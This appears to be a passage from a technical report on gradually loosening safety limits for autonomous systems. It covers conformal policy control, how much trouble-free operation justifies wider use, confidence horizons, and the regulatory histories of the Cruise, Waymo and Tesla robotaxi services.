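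In the second experiment, a program chose which records to learn from next in three datasets, on robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. It preferred records where its predictions were most uncertain. The researchers had made unusual records more likely to break an artificial constraint, so this preference led the program towards violations. Conformal policy control kept violations at the 20% tolerance while prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without any limit. The researchers suggest that avoiding records that broke the constraint made learning more efficient, though they had also given those records noisier labels.

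The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a formula scored them. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols were forbidden, much as some proteins cannot be made in a laboratory. The safe policy had learned from about 100,000 sequences found by an earlier search, and the researchers then trained the model further over 20 rounds. Without a limit, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control limited this share. With tolerances above 60%, the model also found slightly better sequences than without a limit, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

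So a limit can improve results, but in this experiment the tolerances that did so allowed most proposals to fail. Such tolerances are reasonable when a failure wastes only one test. Nobody would accept a 60% failure rate for a robot near people, and the experiment doesn't show that a strict limit would also improve results.

A further test added the method to an existing algorithm that searches for the best point on a surface with unknown forbidden regions. With a tolerance of 40%, violations stayed well below that level at all three settings of the algorithm's randomness, and the results were as good or better. Without the limit, violations were well above 40%, and changing the randomness reduced them only slightly. The method was not compared with SafeOpt or LoSBO, which aim for no violations at all.

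### What an average leaves out

The guarantee covers expected loss and, like KnowNo's, is an average over cases and calibration sets. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that an average is less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular case.

Conformal policy control differs from Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. A Seldonian algorithm returns a policy only if there is strong evidence that the policy satisfies the user's constraint, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of on average. But conformal policy control can make another developer's unsafe policy safe by rejecting some of its actions, which a Seldonian algorithm cannot do.

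The guarantee also depends on a stable environment. As with KnowNo, engineers therefore have to recalibrate when conditions change, for example if the warehouse starts handling heavier boxes.

The same assumption is a problem for agents whose early actions change the situations they face later. Engineers could treat a whole run as one action, but the probability ratios of the steps would then multiply. A policy that makes each of 100 steps 10% more likely makes the whole run about 14,000 times as likely. A limit tight enough to control the risk might keep the new policy almost identical to the old one.

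### Rare disasters and first attempts

The method works only when the possible loss has an upper limit. Suppose a disaster counts as a loss of 1, everything else counts as 0, and the tolerance is one in a million. The imaginary case always counts as a disaster, so with n records it adds 1/(n + 1) to the estimate, even when the combined policy is identical to the safe one. The estimate can therefore meet the tolerance only with about a million records and no disasters. A policy that makes some action five times as likely as the safe policy does would need about five million. With fewer records, the method falls back on the safe policy and nothing improves.

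Prinster and colleagues say that their requirement for a safe policy is weaker than it seems, because any policy with an expected loss below the tolerance meets it. If engineers know little, they can choose a loose tolerance and start from almost any reasonable policy. But a loose tolerance permits more harm, so this helps only where failures do little damage.

The starting policy has to be safe, but it also has to take the actions that engineers want to learn about at least occasionally. If the safe policy never uses the fast grip, the grip's capped value is zero for every β, and the robot can never try it. A policy that never acts is therefore useless as a starting point, even though it is an obvious safe choice for a new kind of system.

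*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* suggests getting a conservative policy from recorded data or a simulator. Its method explores using learned models of how the world responds, and returns to the conservative policy when a pessimistic prediction triggers the switch. This could help a system with no real predecessor, but it again depends on how well those models estimate their own uncertainty.

Engineers could also collect the first records under a fixed limit on severity. For example, the warehouse robot could practise both grips on empty boxes and use those records to choose its first β. But the engineers would need new records and a stricter tolerance before letting it carry anything fragile.

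## How much trouble-free operation justifies wider use?

In the warehouse example, the engineers would move the robot from empty boxes to fragile ones once its record was good enough. People usually loosen a system's limits because it has run for a while without trouble, but a short clean record is only weak evidence that failures are rare.

### What a clean record rules out

If a system fails independently with probability f on each trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For ten trials, this probability is 5% when f is 25.9%, so ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of up to 25.9% at 95% confidence. Ruling out failure rates above a smaller f takes roughly 3/f clean trials.

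| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The 25.9% is an upper bound on the failure rate after ten clean trials, not a forecast. With the uniform prior from the earlier scaling example, the chance that the eleventh trial fails is 1/12, or about 8.3%. Taneja and Weber (2026) give both figures in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, where they criticize rules that let an AI agent act without approval after ten clean runs. They argue that after only ten runs, a flawless agent and one with a 25% failure rate can look the same.

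Small failure rates add up over many actions. An agent that fails on 0.5% of its actions will average five failures in 1,000 actions, and has a 99.3% chance of at least one. An operator who can tolerate only one failure a quarter therefore has to calculate the acceptable failure rate per action from the number of actions the agent will take in that quarter.

Testing many systems also lets some bad ones through by luck, as with the candidate policies in the previous section. If 100 systems all have a failure rate of 5%, which is slightly too high, about five will complete 59 clean trials in a row. A much worse system, one that fails 10% of the time, has only a 0.2% chance of doing so. To keep the chance of promoting any of the 100 below 5%, the operator would have to require 149 clean trials from each.

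Repeated attempts weaken the test further. In Taneja and Weber's scheme, the count returns to zero whenever a person rejects an action. They calculate that a system with a 5% failure rate, right at the limit, would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row, which they present as a drawback of the rule. But this also means that such a system always passes eventually. By the same formula, even a system that fails 10% of the time would pass after about 5,000 on average. A count that restarts after each failure therefore doesn't give 95% confidence unless someone limits the number of attempts.

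### Why road testing cannot prove a fleet safe in advance

When failures are rare, measuring their rate takes an impractical number of trials. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

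Even a safe fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. A fleet ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time, because it would have at least one death over that distance.

Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough to show that a system matches those rates. But a low crash rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if minor and fatal crashes have similar causes.

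The 275 million figure also does not account for what engineers knew before the first mile. *CUBICS* (2026) repeats that mileage alone is not a practical way to demonstrate safety, and models the failure rate separately for different driving situations. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adds prior knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, which engineers can rarely justify. In the conservative version, engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution that fits those beliefs.

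If engineers start out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, they need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as humans. If they start out only 10% confident, they need 476 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the driving needed, but even 69 million miles would take a hundred cars more than three years.

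### The confidence horizon

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much further operation is safe enough given the operation so far. They answer with the confidence horizon, the amount of future operation over which the probability of a mishap stays below a chosen limit. With this approach, one can decide whether three cars may drive for another month without knowing their fatality rate.

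Let P be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause a mishap. If it does have a fault, it causes a mishap on each trip with some unknown probability q. Suppose the system has completed n trips without a mishap, and the operator wants to run it for another k × n trips. Let x = (1 − q)ⁿ, which is the chance that a faulty system would have produced the same clean record. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the further trips are also free of mishaps is

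R = [P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

The denominator is the probability of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the probability of a clean record over both periods.

Nobody knows x, so the method uses whichever value between 0 and 1 makes R lowest. If x is 0, a faulty system would certainly have failed already, so this one must be sound and R is 1. If x is 1, the fault never shows and R is again 1. The minimum is somewhere in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

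(k + 1)x^k + k × [(1 − P)/P] × x^(k+1) = 1

and at that point R equals (k + 1)x^k. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the solution is x ≈ 0.69, and R ≈ 0.94. So an operator who was 90% confident at the start can be at least 94% confident of no mishaps over five times as much operation as the system has already completed.

| Chance that a faulty system would have a clean record (x) | Chance that this system is faulty, given its record | Chance that a fault shows in the next 5n trips | Chance of no mishap (R) |
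|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 3.2% | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| 0.69 | 7.1% | 84% | 94.0% |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | 23% | 97.8% |
| 0.99 | 9.9% | 5% | 99.5% |

The worst fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to show up soon. After 1,000 clean trips, the worst fault would cause a mishap about once in 2,700 trips.

The formula comes from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. They proved that spreading the remaining 10% over many possible values of q never gives a lower result than the worst single value. They also warned about assumptions that only look pessimistic. One such assumption is that a faulty system is equally likely to have any failure probability between 0 and 1, so it fails on half its trips on average. A thousand clean trips would then practically rule out a fault, and the calculated risk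 over the next 5,000 trips would be about 0.01%, compared with 6% in the worst case.

The result depends on k but not on the number of trips, so doubling the clean record doubles the horizon. The next table shows how much prior confidence an operator needs.

| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
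| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A clean record supplies much of the confidence needed for a short extension. It adds very little when the extension is a hundred times as long as the record, because the operator then needs almost as much confidence at the start as at the end. If the operator has no prior confidence, the worst-case R is zero however long the record is.

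### From one test vehicle to nine

Bishop and colleagues consider test cars that each drive 10,000 km a month. The operator is 80% confident that the cars will have no more than one accident per 100 million km, and wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap in each new period. A rate that low adds at most about 1% to the risk over the first 100 vehicle-months, so the operator can treat the rate as zero for now. With P = 0.8, the formula gives k = 3.

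One car drives for a month without a mishap. The horizon is now three vehicle-months, so three cars may drive in the second month. If they also have no mishap, the record is four vehicle-months and the horizon is twelve, so the operator may run nine cars in the third month. If that month also passes without a mishap, the record is 13 vehicle-months and the horizon is 39, which allows nine cars to drive for another 4.3 months.

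In the first month there is no past operation, so the formula guarantees only an 80% chance of no mishap, which is below the operator's standard. The operator has to make that month acceptable in some other way, for example by driving slowly or putting a trained person behind the wheel.

### Why growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is an amount of operation, and a growing fleet uses it up faster. Suppose a factory adds cars at a constant rate. The number of cars is then proportional to time, and the total distance they have driven is proportional to time squared. If t is the time so far and h is the horizon in calendar time, then

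(t + h)² = (k + 1) × t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

With k = 5, a fleet of constant size that has run for five years could run for 25 more, five times as long as it already has. A steadily growing fleet could run for only 7.2 more years, or 1.45 times as long. The production rate doesn't affect this result as long as it stays constant.

If the company doubles production at that point, the horizon drops to 5.8 years. If the factory has added one unit of cars a year for five years, past operation is 5²/2 = 12.5 units, so the horizon is 62.5 units of operation. The fleet starts at 5 and grows by 2 a year, so it will accumulate 5h + h² units of operation over the next h years. Setting this equal to 62.5 gives h ≈ 5.8.

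The drop is much larger when a small trial turns into mass production. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles meant for a restricted site run for two years, which gives those five a horizon of ten years. When the factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it above 15 months. An operator needs this time to notice problems and decide what to do, so a short horizon can be a reason to expand more slowly even when next month's risk looks acceptable.

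### Where the prior confidence comes from

All of these results depend on P. If the right value is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the worst-case risk over five times the past operation rises from 6% to 19%. A clean record can't correct this mistake, because the worst case is a fault that the record would probably have missed.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for P, the history of similar products from the same developers and the share of faults that the developers' checks are known to catch. In both cases, engineers can't be sure that an earlier product had no faults just because nobody has found any. Many organisations don't collect such data.

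A very simple system can plausibly be fault-free, such as an emergency brake on a vehicle that follows a fixed route in a factory. Bishop and colleagues don't expect this of a car that relies on machine learning in ordinary traffic. For such a car, engineers can claim some probability that the failure rate is below a very low limit, as in the example with nine cars. This works for a short time, but the worst-case calculation then uses the limit as the true rate. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trips, the calculation never supports a lower rate, even after a billion clean trips. Engineers need other evidence, such as simulation or further verification, to lower the limit as the fleet grows.

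Experience with safety claims is a reason to choose modest values of P. The first version of the control software for the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it, and early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are often wrong.

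Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, calculate what such errors do to early risk. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and sure that it fails at most once in a thousand. The upper limit on the chance of failure at the next use is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Lowering the claimed rate to one in a trillion would barely change it. Trouble-free operation lowers the limit slowly. With 80% confidence in a rate of one in 100,000, it takes 1,000 trouble-free uses to support a rate of one in 10,000. The paper calls on companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have turned out wrong, and by how much. Until someone does, P is largely a matter of judgement.

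### Repeated conditions and poor records

The formulas assume that trips are independent and that future trips will be of the same kind as past ones. Bishop and colleagues consider independence an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. The second assumption is harder to meet in a small trial, because one test car can't cover every region where the fleet will later drive, and summer trips without mishaps are weak evidence of how the cars will perform in winter.

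Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined cases where engineers are not certain that outcomes are independent. As clean results accumulated, worst-case confidence rose at first but later fell towards zero, because a very long clean run might come from a long stretch of easy conditions, and the calculation gives this explanation more weight as the run grows. The more confident the engineers were in independence, the longer the simple model remained a good approximation. More driving in the same conditions therefore can't remove the doubt, so engineers have to vary the conditions deliberately.

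The record may also come from a system whose every action was reviewed by a person. It then gives the failure rate with review, while the operator wants to know the rate without it. Taneja and Weber know of no way to estimate the second rate from the record alone. An operator could partly address this by recording each action the system was going to take before the reviewer stepped in, if someone can judge what would have followed.

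Bishop and colleagues would ideally count every event that could have caused an accident, but logs often record only serious accidents reliably. A system with no serious accidents in its log might still have had many near misses, which would be an early warning.

### New software and new places

An updated system has no record of its own, and a system moved to a new city faces conditions its record doesn't cover. Discarding the old evidence would be wasteful, but using it as if nothing had changed could be dangerous. Zhao and colleagues introduce a second belief, φ, the engineers' confidence that the new version or city is no worse than the old one.

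Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim in the earlier example. The table shows how many more miles it must drive without a death before engineers can make the same claim about a second city.

| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

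One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. The figure in the last row is higher than the 69 million miles required in the first city, even though the engineers now have more evidence, because their prior belief is weaker. In the first city, they were 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than humans, but for the second they believe only that it is probably no worse.

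A longer trouble-free record in the first city can even increase the miles needed in the second. An extremely good record could mean that the first city was exceptionally safe for this car, which would be no evidence about how safe the second city is.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the same reasoning to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. In their example, difficult situations made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assumed 90% confidence that summer was no worse. A thousand trouble-free winter scenarios then replaced only about 120 trouble-free summer ones. The benefit also levelled off as the winter record grew, because winter driving can't show whether summer is different. They leave software updates to future work.

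For a car that gets frequent updates, the simple formula applies only between one update and the next. The developers can count driving from before an update if they show convincingly that the update made the car no less safe, but small doubts accumulate. If they are 99% confident about each of 20 updates, and the doubts are independent, they can be only about 82% confident that none of the updates made the car less safe.

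### What should happen after a failure

In Bishop and colleagues' basic model, a single mishap removes the justification for further operation. A system without a dangerous fault can't cause a mishap, so P, the probability that the system has no such fault, falls to zero, and so does the guaranteed horizon. Strigini and Povyakalo think engineers should treat critical products this way. After a failure that the design may have caused, they withdraw the product and fix the fault, or show that the design did not cause the failure, or show that the fault causes failures rarely enough to accept.

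The limits should therefore tighten much faster than they loosened. If one of the nine test cars causes a mishap, all nine should return to conditions that were acceptable before anyone relied on P, such as a closed track or a trained driver ready to take over, until engineers know the cause. Going back to three cars is not enough, because all nine run the same software and the case for three also relied on the belief that it was sound.

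This rule is too strict for a large fleet that has been running for years. If the acceptable rate is one mishap in 10 million trips, a system that exactly meets it has a 0.1% chance of a mishap in its first 10,000 trips, 10% in its first million and about 50% in its first 7 million. An early mishap is therefore a strong sign that something is wrong, but a late one may be expected even at the acceptable rate. After many mishaps, ordinary statistics can show whether the rate is acceptable. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet cover the period in between, when there have been only a few.

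Zhao and colleagues' method allows for occasional failures, but confidence returns slowly after one. Suppose the car with 69 million clean miles has a fatal crash, and its makers blame bad luck and change nothing. Under this method, the car needs about 1.5 billion more miles without a death to support the same claim. The requirement is so high because a car that met its makers' target might have been almost perfect, and an almost perfect car would almost never have a fatal crash. The crash therefore counts heavily against the car having met the target.

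How hard it is to regain confidence after a failure also depends on whether the log records the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the log can record the type. After one failure of unknown type, a finite number of failure-free decisions restores the engineers' confidence. If they know the type, they may need up to about 1,000 times as many in one of the cases examined, and with weaker prior knowledge no number is enough. This is because the engineers may be unable to rule out that a monitor meeting its target would never make that type of error. If it never would, a single such error proves that this monitor misses the target.

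A log that omits the types can therefore make recovery look far too easy, even in a calculation designed to be cautious. In that case, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result.

A repaired system is a new version, and the previous version's record counts only as far as the developers can show that the repair made the system no worse. Bishop and colleagues warn that this is hard to assume with machine learning, because repairs may make the failure rate go up and down without lasting improvement. A repaired system should therefore start again under tight limits, with a value of P that accounts for the failure that followed the developers' last estimate.

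## How have driverless cars been given more freedom?

Bishop and colleagues' formulas would let a company calculate how many cars it may run next month. In practice, regulators and companies have used cruder limits. They restrict self-driving to certain streets, speeds, hours and weather, and decide when a car may drive without a person ready to take over.

### Levels and operating conditions

The usual vocabulary for driverless cars comes from SAE International, a standards organisation for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into six levels.

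| Level | What the system does | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, within those conditions |
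| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take over with or without a warning. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is switched on.

The limited conditions, called the system's operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, hours and weather its makers designed it for. A taxi that drives itself only on dry city streets is at Level 4, and so is one that can also handle freeways and snow.

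A car's automation level describes who is driving, not how safe the car is. A car that crashed every day could still be Level 4, and a Level 2 car with an attentive driver might be much safer. Under California's rules, a car can count as autonomous if its makers designed it "with the goal of" reaching Level 3 or above, so the level can reflect what the makers intend as much as what the car can already do.

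The operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself, has more to do with safety. A low speed limit makes crashes less severe, and shorter operating hours reduce how much the car drives. Keeping it away from heavy rain or railway crossings makes it less likely to fail on a given mile.

### California's three stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for driverless cars on the state's roads. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules in April 2026. The details are in the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A company that wants to run cars without drivers has to go through three stages.

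| Stage | Test miles required first | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None on public roads | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble the planned domain; a safety case |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a driver | A safety case; reports of system failures, collisions and hard braking |
| Public deployment | 50,000 without a driver | A safety case; reports of collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck in traffic |

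A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles at each stage, up to 400,000 of which can come from outside California.

None of these steps depends on a stated level of statistical confidence. A company has to drive the miles and report what went wrong, but the permit requirements set no maximum number of crashes. Before deployment, officials have to decide whether the evidence shows that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define numerically.

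Driving 50,000 miles without a crash can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. At the national rate in the previous section, about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, an average driver has a 91% chance of covering that distance without a crash, and one who crashes ten times as often still has a 39% chance. A driver is also on board for the first 50,000 miles and can prevent crashes, so those miles don't show how often the software would crash alone. They can still reveal frequent problems and give officials some data to examine.

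After deployment, a company needs new approval to add areas, road types or hours, or to drop a weather restriction. It has to complete another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. It also needs approval to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. On the same type of road, it could raise the top speed from 30 to 45 mph without applying, although a car that crashes at 45 mph has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy as one that crashes at 30 mph.

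The safety case describes the expected fleet, but fleet size is not on the list of changes that need approval. Under that list, a company can add more cars of an approved model without applying again. The rules are therefore stricter about new conditions than about growth, even though growth alone can quickly use up a confidence horizon.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in California. It needed a second permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry paying passengers. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) approved a small night-time service, and its *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) removed most of the limits 14 months later.

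| | June 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Selected streets outside the dense downtown | All of San Francisco |
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | All day |
| Top speed | 30 mph | 35 mph |
| Fleet | Up to 30 cars, as Cruise proposed | No limit |

The original cars also stayed off the road in heavy rain or fog. The speed limit made crashes less severe, while the other limits reduced exposure and kept the cars out of difficult traffic. The expansion raised the energy of a crash at top speed by about 36%, but it mainly increased exposure, because the cars could now carry paying passengers through busy streets at any hour.

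Both decisions were based on little evidence. In 2022, companies in the CPUC's pilot programmes had driven fewer than 2 million miles with passengers, and Cruise had driven less than 1% of those. The CPUC admitted that it could not describe the net safety impact of driverless cars, but it judged that the limits on the service kept the risks down. Several cities wanted Cruise to seek approval before it went beyond 30 cars, but the CPUC did not require this.

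By the time of the 2023 decision, Cruise had reported five collisions under its driverless permit, none of which injured anyone. San Francisco's transport agencies were more worried about other incidents, including 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars that emergency callers had reported in the last seven months of 2022. Most of the stops involved Cruise, and one of its cars had also driven over a fire hose. The city wanted to keep the service out of downtown and peak hours, and to let the fleet grow in fixed steps.

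The CPUC agreed that minor incidents could be early warnings of serious ones, but it had no performance thresholds that Cruise had to meet, and it left the cars' technical safety to the DMV. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected that the approval was based only on the passenger safety plan being complete and seeming reasonable.

The city had also calculated that Cruise's injury rate was higher than human drivers'. The CPUC rejected the comparison because it used only about 790,000 miles and a national average that did not account for the type of road. A safety driver was on board in three of the four collisions. The criticisms were fair, but such a short record could not have shown that the cars were safe either. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering 790,000 miles without a reported injury.

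The DMV soon asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire truck, InsideEVs reported. Then, on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too.

Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, found that a Cruise robotaxi had several possible ways to avoid its first impact with a woman. Its software could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit. The car stopped after the collision, but it misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, according to Fortune (2024). It dragged the woman 20 feet and severely injured her.

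A lower speed limit would not have prevented the dragging, because the car had already stopped and moved off again. Pulling over is normally sensible, since a stopped car blocks traffic, but here it caused further harm. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). A year of quiet night-time driving was unlikely to expose this fault, which occurred only under a rare combination of events.

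On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. The main reasons given in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not disclosed the pullover manoeuvre at a meeting the day after the crash. Regulators who loosen limits based on a company's record depend on the company to report its failures.

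The DMV still let Cruise test with a safety driver, which returned it to the first stage. This is close to what Bishop and colleagues' model recommends after a mishap. Cruise then stopped all driving on public roads for a time, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The 2026 rules give the DMV more options between doing nothing and suspending a company. It can reduce the company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car again, and it lifts the restriction when the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

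### Waymo

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded over a longer period. It opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023. It added Los Angeles in 2024, and Austin and Atlanta in 2025. The public could not take driverless trips on freeways until November 2025.

Regulators and companies have usually relaxed one safeguard while keeping another. In February 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to carry passengers around San Francisco at any hour and at up to 65 mph, but only with a safety driver (CPUC, 2022). Cruise's equivalent permit was for nights only, at up to 30 mph. Waymo's later driverless service kept passengers off freeways for years. This reduced exposure and also the likely severity of crashes, since a car at 65 mph has about 3.4 times the kinetic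 energy it has at 35 mph.

Waymo's early record did not show that its cars were safer than human drivers. In their first million miles without a human driver, they had two collisions of the kind people normally report to the police, according to Waymo (2023). That is about the national average for human drivers. With so few collisions, the true rate could easily have been anywhere between 0.2 and 7 per million miles.

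By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles by themselves. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The analysis covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from reports that federal safety regulators require (Waymo, 2025). It compares these crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault (Waymo, 2026). Ignoring fault makes the comparison harder to manipulate, since nobody has to judge who caused each crash.

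The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. If an 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes, human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles, and Waymo's cars had about 185, or 0.7 per million. The national figure for human drivers is only 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. That figure counts injuries instead of crashes, but most of Waymo's advantage would disappear in a comparison with it. The local benchmark is fairer because city streets have far more crashes per mile than the country as a whole, but the result depends on how well Waymo has matched the human driving to its own.

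The figure for serious injuries comes from very few crashes. In an earlier update, at 170 million miles, Waymo reported a 92% reduction and estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving 4 million miles a week. Those numbers imply about 40 expected crashes and about three actual ones. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 78% and 98% from chance alone. Even a 78% reduction would be a large improvement.

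The evidence on deaths is even weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would average only about three deaths over 270 million miles, so a small difference in the count means little. The figures also provide little evidence about new conditions. Waymo built its benchmarks for surface streets, not freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out that the cars are restricted to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

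Waymo has expanded as evidence has accumulated, but it didn't use the published crash rates as the test for each step. It describes them as a retrospective check and says it uses a separate method to judge whether the cars are ready. Outsiders can see that the earlier steps turned out well, but they can't tell from the crash rates how strong the evidence was when Waymo took each one.

Waymo has not always tightened its limits when something went wrong. In late 2025, its cars in Austin repeatedly passed school buses stopped for children. The school district asked the company to stay off the roads during school bus pickup and drop-off hours, but Waymo kept driving and updated the software through a recall. A temporary limit on hours would have reduced exposure to a known fault until the company could show that the update worked.

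### Tesla

Tesla relied mainly on people in the car. It started a robotaxi service in part of Austin in June 2025, with a small fleet, invited passengers and an employee in the front passenger seat as a monitor who could stop the car. It enlarged the area several times over the following months. When it added freeway trips, it moved the monitor to the driver's seat, a stronger safeguard at speeds where a crash would be more severe. In January 2026, it began running a few cars in Austin without a monitor, alongside others that still had one.

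In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla put employees in the driver's seat from the start. A service is Level 2 if a person has to supervise the system throughout. California issues driverless testing permits only for Levels 4 and 5, and the required 50,000 miles must be driven autonomously under a testing permit. A long record of Level 2 trips therefore wouldn't move a company to the next stage.

A monitor mainly lowers the probability that a software error leads to a crash. A monitor who brakes too late to prevent a crash can still make it less severe, but an employee in the passenger seat has fewer ways to intervene than a driver. The limits on area and fleet size reduced exposure to such errors.

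A monitored car's record doesn't show how often the car would fail without the monitor, and the same is true of an AI agent whose actions a person reviews. Before its first unmonitored trips, Tesla published no estimate of how many crashes its monitors had prevented. Its robotaxi service kept growing despite the crashes it reported to federal regulators in 2025, but Tesla withheld the descriptions of those crashes as confidential, so outsiders could not check whether the expansion was based on its record.

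### Does slow expansion cost lives?

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, limits on them also do harm, because people drive the miles that the cars could have driven. Waymo's fleet was preventing an estimated one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. If a regulator had delayed a doubling of that fleet by a year, about 46 more of these crashes would have happened. This assumes that the extra cars would have replaced human driving on similar streets. If they had replaced bus journeys, the benefit would have been smaller.

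Waymo could make this estimate only after its cars had driven a very long way. When a company first asks to expand, nobody knows whether its cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose that over the 100 million miles a new fleet could drive in a year, human drivers would have 100 serious crashes, a good driverless system would have 10, and a bad one would have 400. If the system is good, delaying the launch by a year leads to 90 more crashes. If it is bad and nobody stops it, launching at once leads to 300 more. Launching at once is better only if the system has more than about a 77% chance of being good.

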